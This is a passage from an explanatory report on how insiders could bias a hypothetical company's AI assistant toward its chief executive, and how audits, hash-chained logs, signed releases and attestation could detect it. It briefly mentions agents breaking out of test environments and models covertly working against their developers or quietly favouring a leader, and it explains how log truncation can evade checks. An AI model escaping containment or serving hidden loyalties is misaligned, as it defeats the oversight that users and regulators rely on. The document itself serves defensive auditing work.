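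Approvers also need to know how a sentence in the system prompt changes the model's answers. After the April problems, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Holmgate could do the same and include matched questions about Dreyer and rival executives in its tests. An approver would then see that a bland sentence about sources had raised Dreyer's share of favourable answers by 10 points and Varga's by 2.

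A chief executive can undermine all of this by choosing the approvers or narrowing the access. Dreyer could appoint two allies as approvers, move the safety reviewer to another project, or declare the prompt a trade secret that only five people may open. Security staff would then enforce the new restriction, as their job requires. They also can't be expected to stop every capable insider. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service. It recommends that companies report the details of these defences mainly to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit those details, but a chief executive could probably learn them anyway.

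The objection is serious, but it doesn't make the safeguards useless, because a leader has to take visible steps to get around them. If Dreyer cut the number of people who can read a file from 200 to five, some of the 195 who lost access would wonder why. Holmgate could make such steps harder by drawing the second approver at random from a long list. It could also require a second approval before anyone removes a safety reviewer's access, and notify an independent board member each time. None of this would help much if Dreyer also controlled the board, which is one reason to involve people from outside the company.

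### What outside evaluators can see

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside an AI company with access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the evaluators whatever they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse. Outside evaluators haven't absorbed the company's assumptions, and the chief executive can't reassign them to another project. METR's three weeks at Anthropic are some evidence that embedded assessments work.

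Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to InternetUA's report on the announcement that month, the team has six members, with company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

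This is a large change from METR's earlier work at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had to rely on a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers. METR describes Anthropic's right to redact in that case as covering any non-public information, which is broader than the categories in the October announcement.

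Redaction would matter a good deal at Holmgate, where the decisive evidence might be one confidential sentence. An evaluator could perhaps report that the prompt favoured the chief executive but not quote the sentence, so readers would have to trust the evaluator.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations taking part. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it is sharing resources as each assessment requires, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. It also quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". The table shows what each evaluator will examine, and whether that includes the parts of a product that could make a sound model serve its company's leader.

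| Arrangement | Evaluators | What they examine | Product prompts, routing and output filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six people | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Not named, though the access may be broad enough |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Outside the stated focus |
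| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal activity, mainly to monitor and debug training | Outside the stated focus |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Outside the stated focus |
| OpenAI | Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Outside the stated focus |
| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | Left open by the pledge as Anthropic summarises it | Left open |

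OpenAI's evaluators may still come across a relevant router in the source code they receive, or a relevant filter among the safeguards they study. But none of them has been asked to check whether ChatGPT's instructions favour OpenAI's chief executive.

The gap is a little surprising, because evaluators have argued for a wide view. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' September commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment. The arrangement Apollo then reached, described in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), concerns internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar minimum scope, consisting of monitoring of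 internal AI agents, restrictions on those agents, and model alignment. These priorities are sensible in a year when agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, but they leave checking a public chatbot's prompt for later.

Even the work on alignment might miss a loyalty to Dreyer. Apollo asks whether a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, but a model that quietly protects its developer's chief executive may be doing exactly what the most powerful person there intended. To find such a loyalty, auditors would have to ask whether the model treats that person's interests as special.

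The White House accord could widen the scope of audits to the whole product. But Anthropic describes the pledge as one to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which could also mean auditing only the model. If the companies also agreed to require a second approval for every change to a live prompt or router, auditors would have a specific rule to check. An Illinois bill, SB 315, also requires annual independent audits of large developers, but these test compliance with rules that are largely about catastrophic risk, and a missing fine would be far less serious than that.

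An employee who suspects something also needs to know whether she can talk to the evaluators. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it speaks substantively with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

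Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Under such terms, the Holmgate evaluator would do better to give an assessor something it can check itself than an account it may be unable to publish. For example, she could suggest comparing the live prompt with the approved version of 3 March, which the assessor could do without quoting her.

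The company also controls how much the assessors can see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, although Sam Altman had promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant any request for more access, and bars Transluce from publishing results about models used only inside the company. Dreyer could limit an assessment of Holmgate in all these ways without breaking the agreement.

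But Transluce has kept two useful rights. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will report publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. An assessor at Holmgate with the same rights could ask for the live system prompts, routing rules and filter categories, and the public would learn of any refusal.

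## What traces each route leaves and how to preserve them

If the sentence that protected Dreyer was in Holmgate's system prompt only in April, an assessor who asks for the live prompt in June won't see it. The assessor needs a copy from April, which exists only if somebody saved one and nobody deleted it. If the preference was trained into the model instead, the April checkpoint will behave in June as it did in April, provided Holmgate still has it. But the assessor can't tell from the checkpoint file who wanted the preference there.

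### The records Holmgate may have

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that when an AI system causes harm, the company often can't work out which version was live, what data had influenced it or who had approved it. Some records usually exist but are scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and emails.

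The table lists what the Holmgate team should look for. The times are inferred from ordinary practice at software companies, so the team should replace them with the ones in Holmgate's own deletion rules.

| Trace | How long it usually lasts | Who can usually delete it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deployment** | | | |
| Version history of prompts and source lists | Years | Administrators of the version-control system | The wording, the date and the account that saved it |
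| Approval records | Months or years | Administrators of the ticket or email system | Who agreed to a change, and the reason they gave |
| Configuration and routing logs | Weeks or months | Serving engineers | Which model and settings answered a request |
| Stored requests | Days to months | Privacy and data teams, sometimes the user | What the model received and wrote |
| Users' screenshots | As long as somebody keeps them | The user | What one person saw, if the image is genuine |
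| **Training** | | | |
| Checkpoints | Years for released models, perhaps only days for intermediate copies | Research infrastructure staff | How the model behaves, and roughly when that changed |
| Datasets | Months or years | Data teams | Which examples the model learned from |
| Job records | Months or years | Research infrastructure staff | Which account started a run, with which code and data |
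| Computing bills | Years, for accounting | Finance staff, though a cloud provider has its own copy | That a run of a certain size took place |

Most of these records identify an account, which doesn't always show who made a change or who wanted it. Several engineers may share an account, or an engineer may have saved an edit because Dreyer asked for it in person. Approval records come closest to showing who wanted a change, so they are the records that someone with something to hide would most want to avoid creating.

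A monthly compute bill is weak evidence of whether someone retrained the assistant, because the run can be too small to notice in the total. For example, retraining on 64 chips for ten hours uses 640 chip-hours. If Holmgate has 20,000 chips running all day, it uses 480,000 chip-hours, so the extra run adds about 0.13% to that day's use and even less to the month's. The team needs the list of individual jobs, and should ask about any job that has no dataset or project attached.

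Ojewale and colleagues propose recording technical events and human decisions in one log. When somebody changes the live configuration, the software adds an entry with the prompt version, the retrieval settings and the time. When a training run saves a checkpoint, the software adds an entry with the version of the code and data. A person who approves a release has to enter a name, a reason and any conditions. The researchers built a small working version that needed few changes to common training and serving software.

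A change log shows the order of events but not their causes. If Holmgate's log shows a sentence added to the system prompt on 4 March and the first biased answer is from 5 March, the team still has to test the assistant with and without that sentence to find out whether it caused the bias.

### Three kinds of lasting

People sometimes mix up three questions when they call training the more "permanent" route: how long the behaviour lasts, how long the evidence lasts, and how many people can understand the evidence.

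| Change | The behaviour lasts | The evidence lasts | Who can understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the system prompt | Until somebody deletes the sentence | As long as a copy survives | Anyone who can read |
| A routing rule for certain accounts | Until somebody removes the rule | As long as the rule's history and the logs survive | An engineer, though anyone can read a list of names |
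| A lower filter threshold for one name | Until somebody restores the setting | As long as the configuration history survives | Someone who can test the filter |
| A trained preference | As long as the company uses the checkpoint, and perhaps in later models | As long as the checkpoint survives | Specialists, who may disagree |

A system prompt can be deleted in minutes, but if someone saves a copy, a journalist, judge or board member can read the instruction for themselves. They may still disagree about why it was there.

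With a checkpoint, specialists can repeat a test years later, use better tools than the original investigators had, and check one another's work, none of which is possible with a screenshot. Their results will probably be percentages with error ranges, though. A board that hears "the April checkpoint favours Dreyer in 30% of answers, compared with 19% for Varga" learns something important about the model, but not who caused the difference. To find that out, the team needs the job records and the training data.

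Checkpoints are also at risk of deletion because they are large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, about 100 million times as much as a 20-kilobyte system prompt. If one training run saves 500 checkpoints, they fill a petabyte. Storing that much data is expensive, so Holmgate has a good reason to delete most of them, and an engineer who clears old storage in May may unknowingly destroy the best evidence.

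### The archived WhatsApp pages

Outside copies can preserve instructions that a company later removes. WhatsApp's page about deleting an account contained hidden instructions to its support chatbot, including one not to recommend a regulator. WhatsApp removed them, but anyone can still read them because the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves copies of public web pages, copied the page on 9 October 2026. Its copy from 18 October lacks the hidden text.

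Those two copies show that the removal happened within a period of almost nine days. Saltman narrowed that to about 52 hours. Both of the troubling notes were still there when Redact checked at 21:40 UTC on 15 October, and all the hidden blocks were gone by 02:08 on 18 October.

Redact also saved its own copies of the pages, and the two sets support each other. Redact has a commercial interest in the story, so a sceptic could ask whether it had altered its files. The Archive has no obvious stake, and its copy confirms the text of the page where the exact wording matters most. Even if WhatsApp had never admitted to the notes, the archived copy would have shown what WhatsApp's website sent out, though not which chatbot the text was for.

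The copies don't show who wrote or approved the notes. They also don't show when the notes first appeared, unless someone finds an earlier copy of the page without them. Those details would have to come from WhatsApp's own version history.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how AI companies disclose changes to their models, also used archived pages from one, three, six and twelve months earlier to help reconstruct documentation that had since changed. The Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' legal terms, recorded a change to WhatsApp's privacy policy in March 2026. *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* (Duong, 2026) reports that using the chatbot now also sends Meta "log and troubleshooting information". An investigator could learn from such a change that a company has records worth requesting.

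A web archive can save only what a website sends to the public. It would have copies of Holmgate's help pages, and of its system prompt if Holmgate published it, but nothing from a private prompt or a routing rule. It could also miss a sentence that was live for only an afternoon, if it made no copy during that time.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Inside the company, the person who changed a prompt may also be able to change the record of it. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by including in each entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and can also show whether two checkpoints are identical.

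Here is an invented example, with four-character hashes. Real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Event | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: reviewers approve prompt 12 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 4 March: R. Lind adds a sentence about sources | 7c1e | e09b |
| 3 | 5 March: prompt 13 goes live | e09b | 4ab2 |

A computer calculates each hash from the event and the previous hash. If somebody later replaces Lind's name in entry 2, the hash of that entry changes to, say, b526. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, e09b, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

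But a person who controls the whole log can also recalculate entry 3 and every later entry. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted genetic design, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. The chain catches accidents and edits by people without special access, but a privileged insider could rewrite it. The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone outside. If an independent board member has written down 4ab2 and the rewritten log ends in a different hash, they can tell somebody has changed it.

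Deleting entries from the end of a log is also hard to detect, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but this is too optimistic if the auditor has only the log. *CATP* (2026), a design for recording AI agents' permissions, includes a test with a 600-entry log and an auditor who held outside copies of the hashes at entries 200 and 400. Cutting the log to 350 entries passed the log's own check, but the auditor caught it because entry 400 was missing. Cutting it to 550 entries passed both checks.

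The time between outside copies therefore determines how much somebody can delete unnoticed. Holmgate could easily eliminate most of that time by sending the information for the outside witness every ten minutes, since it took up less than 200 bytes each time in the *CATP* test.

None of this helps if the event was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an AI agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, but a second log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

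The equivalent at Holmgate would be an engineer who edits the prompt directly on a server, bypassing the approval system. The approval log would have no record of the change, and no gap or inconsistency to suggest one. To catch it, Holmgate needs a separate record of what the servers loaded, made by software that the prompt editors don't control. The servers could send the security team or an outside auditor the hash of every prompt they load. A hash that matches no approved version would reveal the change.

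The team needs only one authentic captured prompt and the full list of approvals to show that Holmgate served an unapproved prompt at least once, but it would need a complete record of everything the servers loaded to show that this never happened.

The same method can protect the captured prompt. Two people from different teams should make the copy together, note the time and request number, calculate the file's hash and give the hash to the board member or auditor, who can't work out the contents from it. If somebody later claims that the team invented the sentence, the outsider can confirm that the file already existed in that form when they received the hash. The copy could still have been false when the team saved it, which is why two people should make it.

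### Signed releases

With a digital signature, the record also shows who approved a release. Before a release, Holmgate lists the hashes of the checkpoint, system prompt, filter settings and routing rules. The people who approve the release sign the list with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that no file on the list has changed. Holmgate can then set its servers to refuse any file that isn't on a signed list.

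A signature on the checkpoint alone won't reveal changes to the prompt, so the team should check exactly which files the signed list contains. It should also find out who holds the keys. A signature proves only that somebody used a particular key, which means very little if Dreyer's assistant keeps the only one in a desk drawer. It would be better to give separate keys to the two people who must approve a change.

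A signature also can't show an outsider that Holmgate's servers obey the rule. For that, the servers themselves have to provide evidence.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation relies on a protected area inside a computer chip, called a trusted execution environment, which other software on the machine can't read or alter. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give the basic procedure:

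1. The verifier, who might be an auditor or a program on a customer's phone, chooses a fresh random number called a nonce and sends it to the server.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the code in the protected area. Engineers call this the measurement.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the nonce with a secret key that the hardware protects:

   attestation = Sign(secret key; Hash(code), nonce)

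4. The verifier uses the matching public key to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The nonce shows that the server made the attestation just now and isn't replaying last month's.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with that of software somebody has already inspected.

The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Duddu and He do not consider attacks that extract secrets from the hardware indirectly. For Holmgate, the most important step is the last one, in which somebody reads the program to find out whether it favours Dreyer, because a matching hash shows only that the server is running a known program.

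The check doesn't cover a system prompt that the program reads from a separate file after it starts, so Dreyer could change that file without changing the hash of the code. To cover the prompt, Holmgate has to include the file in the measurement or have the measured program add the prompt's hash to what the chip signs. The same applies to routing rules, filter thresholds and lists of preferred websites.

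*Trust, but verify* (2025) raises another objection. Even if an auditor confirms that a certain model is running in a protected area, the company could be answering the public with a different one. That is a fair criticism of attestation alone, but encryption can deal with much of it. If the customer's device encrypts a question so that only the attested server can read it, no other server can answer it unless the attested program passes the question on. An inspector can check whether it does by reading the code.

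### What Apple's system covers

Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024 to run the larger models behind its phones' AI features, works this way. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the measurements of all the code on these servers in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and promises to publish the software itself within 90 days. Before sending a request, the user's device checks that a server's measurement matches a release in the log, then encrypts the request for that server and a small group of others.

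An Apple executive who wanted to run a biased version on these servers would therefore have to list it in the public log. Researchers might have to wait up to 90 days to get the software, but nobody can remove a release from the log without someone noticing.

The software that distributes requests is outside the protected area, so Apple limits the information available to it. The software can't read the request and receives nothing that identifies the user, and a relay run by an independent company hides the user's internet address. A rule that sent 400 reporters and regulators to a special model would be very hard to run on such a system, because the router couldn't identify them.

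The location of the system prompt is less obvious. Apple says the user's device assembles a request containing the prompt, the desired model and some settings. A hidden instruction could come from the device's software, or from the server software, where researchers could look for it. The contents list of Apple's security guide, reproduced on the website ConductAtlas, includes an appendix on services whose configuration can change while a server is running. An auditor should ask whether any of that configuration can affect an answer, and whether the measurement covers it.

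In 2026, Apple began running some of these models on Google's servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of the hardware and says that attestation for the most sensitive components relies on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple was introducing the full protections gradually over the summer. It still decides which software its devices will trust, so the arrangement protects users from a dishonest cloud provider better than from a dishonest Apple. For protection from Apple itself, users depend on researchers who read what the company publishes.

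Apple's design also makes suspicious answers harder to investigate. It deletes each request after answering, keeps no general-purpose logs and gives Apple's staff no way to see users' data. Users have good reasons to want this. If one of them received a suspicious answer, however, Apple could prove which software was running but could not retrieve the question or the reply, so the only copy would be the user's.

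### Attesting prompts and routers elsewhere

Other companies sell attested AI services, mostly to customers who want to keep their data private. Cohere's *Security Model* says its service aims to prevent everyone involved, including Cohere, from reading customers' questions and answers. Google Cloud offers software that lets an app check a server before sending it a prompt. These protections are valuable, but a service could keep every question secret and still add a sentence praising its chief executive.

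"Attested" can thus cover less than a buyer expects. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides responsibility among several parties. One supplies the attestation tools, while the application's developer is responsible for handling prompts, the gateway that receives requests and how long data is kept. If that developer is Holmgate, the hardware's guarantee may not cover the part the team is worried about.

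Attestation can cover routing. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* describes a router that runs in its own attested area and forwards questions only to attested models. The company also says that it doesn't filter requests made through its API. This is the vendor's own description, but customers can check part of it, which isn't possible with every service. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for an open version of Apple's system, describes the guarantees of Google's Private AI Compute as difficult to verify.

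Researchers have also tried to check the computation instead of the machine. *TOPLOC* (2025) presents a method designed partly to guard against hidden prompts and deliberately biased models. The server saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it answers. Another party can later run the same input through the same model and compare its activity with the fingerprint. In the experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. The checker needs the weights and the prompt, so the method suits openly available models. An outside auditor with confidential access to Holmgate's weights and prompts could also use it to check old answers, even long after somebody had changed the live service.

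Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for that access. *Trust, but verify* reported in 2025 that the best methods took 13 minutes to prove a single run of a small model. *FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) aims to give production services proofs that anyone could check on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights or the hidden system prompt. Even if it succeeds, somebody will still have to read the prompt, because a proof that Holmgate used the same secret instructions for everyone would rule out special treatment for journalists but not instructions that favour Dreyer in every conversation.

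Ordinary customers of the large AI companies have none of this yet. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven published numerical safety results, but none let outsiders verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use were the ones it had tested. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated. None of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot used.

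A stable model name doesn't identify which version was running. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Dated names are better, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that they fix only the public label, not the configuration behind it. OpenAI returns a code that is supposed to identify that configuration, but the same study found it unreliable even for dated models.

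The technical obstacles are smaller than this record suggests. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found that an evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the model is bit-for-bit identical. Holmgate could likewise hash each version of its prompts and routing rules and keep the old ones, without publishing them.

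### Keeping retired models

Customers can no longer test a model after a company retires it, and nobody can if the company deletes the weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as it exists. Its reasons included research, users' attachment to the models and the models' possible welfare, but the preserved weights would also help an investigator test a retired model.

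The commitment covers only released models, but the checkpoint needed to date a change may be an intermediate one that no customer ever used. It also covers only weights, and a preserved model can't reproduce the answers customers received without its old system prompt, filters and search settings. The company also holds the copies, so at Holmgate the same promise would leave the evidence with Dreyer's staff. An outside custodian could hold an encrypted copy, or at least its hash, which would expose any later substitution.

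Outsiders sometimes happen to get extra time to examine a retired model because another company still hosts it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Amazon offered one of Cohere's models for 338 days after Cohere had retired it. A researcher with questions about a retired model can check whether another host still offers it, though that host may use different filters.

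### Duties to keep logs and disclose prompts

The law gives the Holmgate team limited help. Ojewale and colleagues explain that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems so that regulators can check whether they worked as intended. The Act usually requires those logs to be kept for at least six months. But "high-risk" refers to uses such as hiring or credit decisions, and a general assistant that compares chief executives would not normally qualify.

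Duties to disclose system prompts are rarer. A US executive order of July 2025 covers political neutrality in AI models that federal agencies buy. It allows suppliers to meet its transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, but gives the public no right to see them. Other customers can negotiate their own terms. A newspaper that buys Holmgate's assistant, for example, could ask for notice of every prompt change and a year of routing records.

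Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules focus on the model and neglect the system around it. They propose that companies log and disclose changes to system prompts, classifiers, retrieval and routing within a fixed period. They also want legal protection for researchers who test these services in good faith, because six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it.

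Courts can order companies to keep records longer than they normally would. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. It objected to the order on privacy grounds, and the duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Because the normal period can be this short, and extending it can reduce other users' privacy, a request to preserve records at Holmgate should name particular dates, accounts and systems.

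### What an employee can preserve

The evaluator shouldn't copy the prompt and the logs to a personal drive. Doing so could break her contract or the law, expose customers' private conversations and give Holmgate a reason to discuss her conduct instead of Dreyer's. It would also weaken the evidence, since nobody could be sure what had happened to the files afterwards.

She can do a good deal without taking anything:

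- **Describe where the evidence is.** A report can identify a request number, a file's version, a log and a range of dates, so that someone with authority can secure them.
- **Ask for preservation in writing.** A request to the legal or compliance team to suspend deletion puts the company on notice. In the US, a company that can foresee a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant records, and destroying them after such a request looks much worse than routine deletion.
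- **Save what the public can see.** She can ask the Internet Archive to copy a public help page. She can also keep the answers she receives through an ordinary customer account at home, with the full question, the date and the settings, if her contract and the service's terms allow it.
- **Keep a dated account of what she noticed.** Her notes may themselves contain confidential information, so she should ask a lawyer where to keep them.

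If the legal team reports to Dreyer, she may need to go to an independent board member, an outside evaluator or a regulator. Her legal protection depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of that law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A missing fine would probably not count as a catastrophic danger. It might matter under consumer or securities law if Holmgate had misled customers or investors, and those laws have their own reporting channels.

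US trade secret law also gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity protects the disclosure, and she shouldn't read it as permission to search for files or copy them in bulk. Holmgate's lawyers represent the company, so she should speak to her own employment lawyer before sending anything outside it.
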